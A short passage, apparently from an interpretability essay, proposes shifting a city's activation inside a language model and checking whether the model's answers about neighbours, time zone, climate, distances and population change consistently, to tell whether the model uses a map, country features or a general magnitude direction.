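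Davis's idea would work better as an intervention. A researcher could shift a city's activation by a known distance and ask the model for the city's neighbours, time zone, climate and distance to several other cities. If the model uses a map, all the answers should change together and by the right amounts. If it uses country features, the answers should jump from one country's to another's. If the shift follows a general direction for larger numbers, the model's answer for the city's population would change as well. The researcher has to measure the model's answers rather than the probe's, because adding a multiple of the probe's weights to an activation always changes the probe's prediction.
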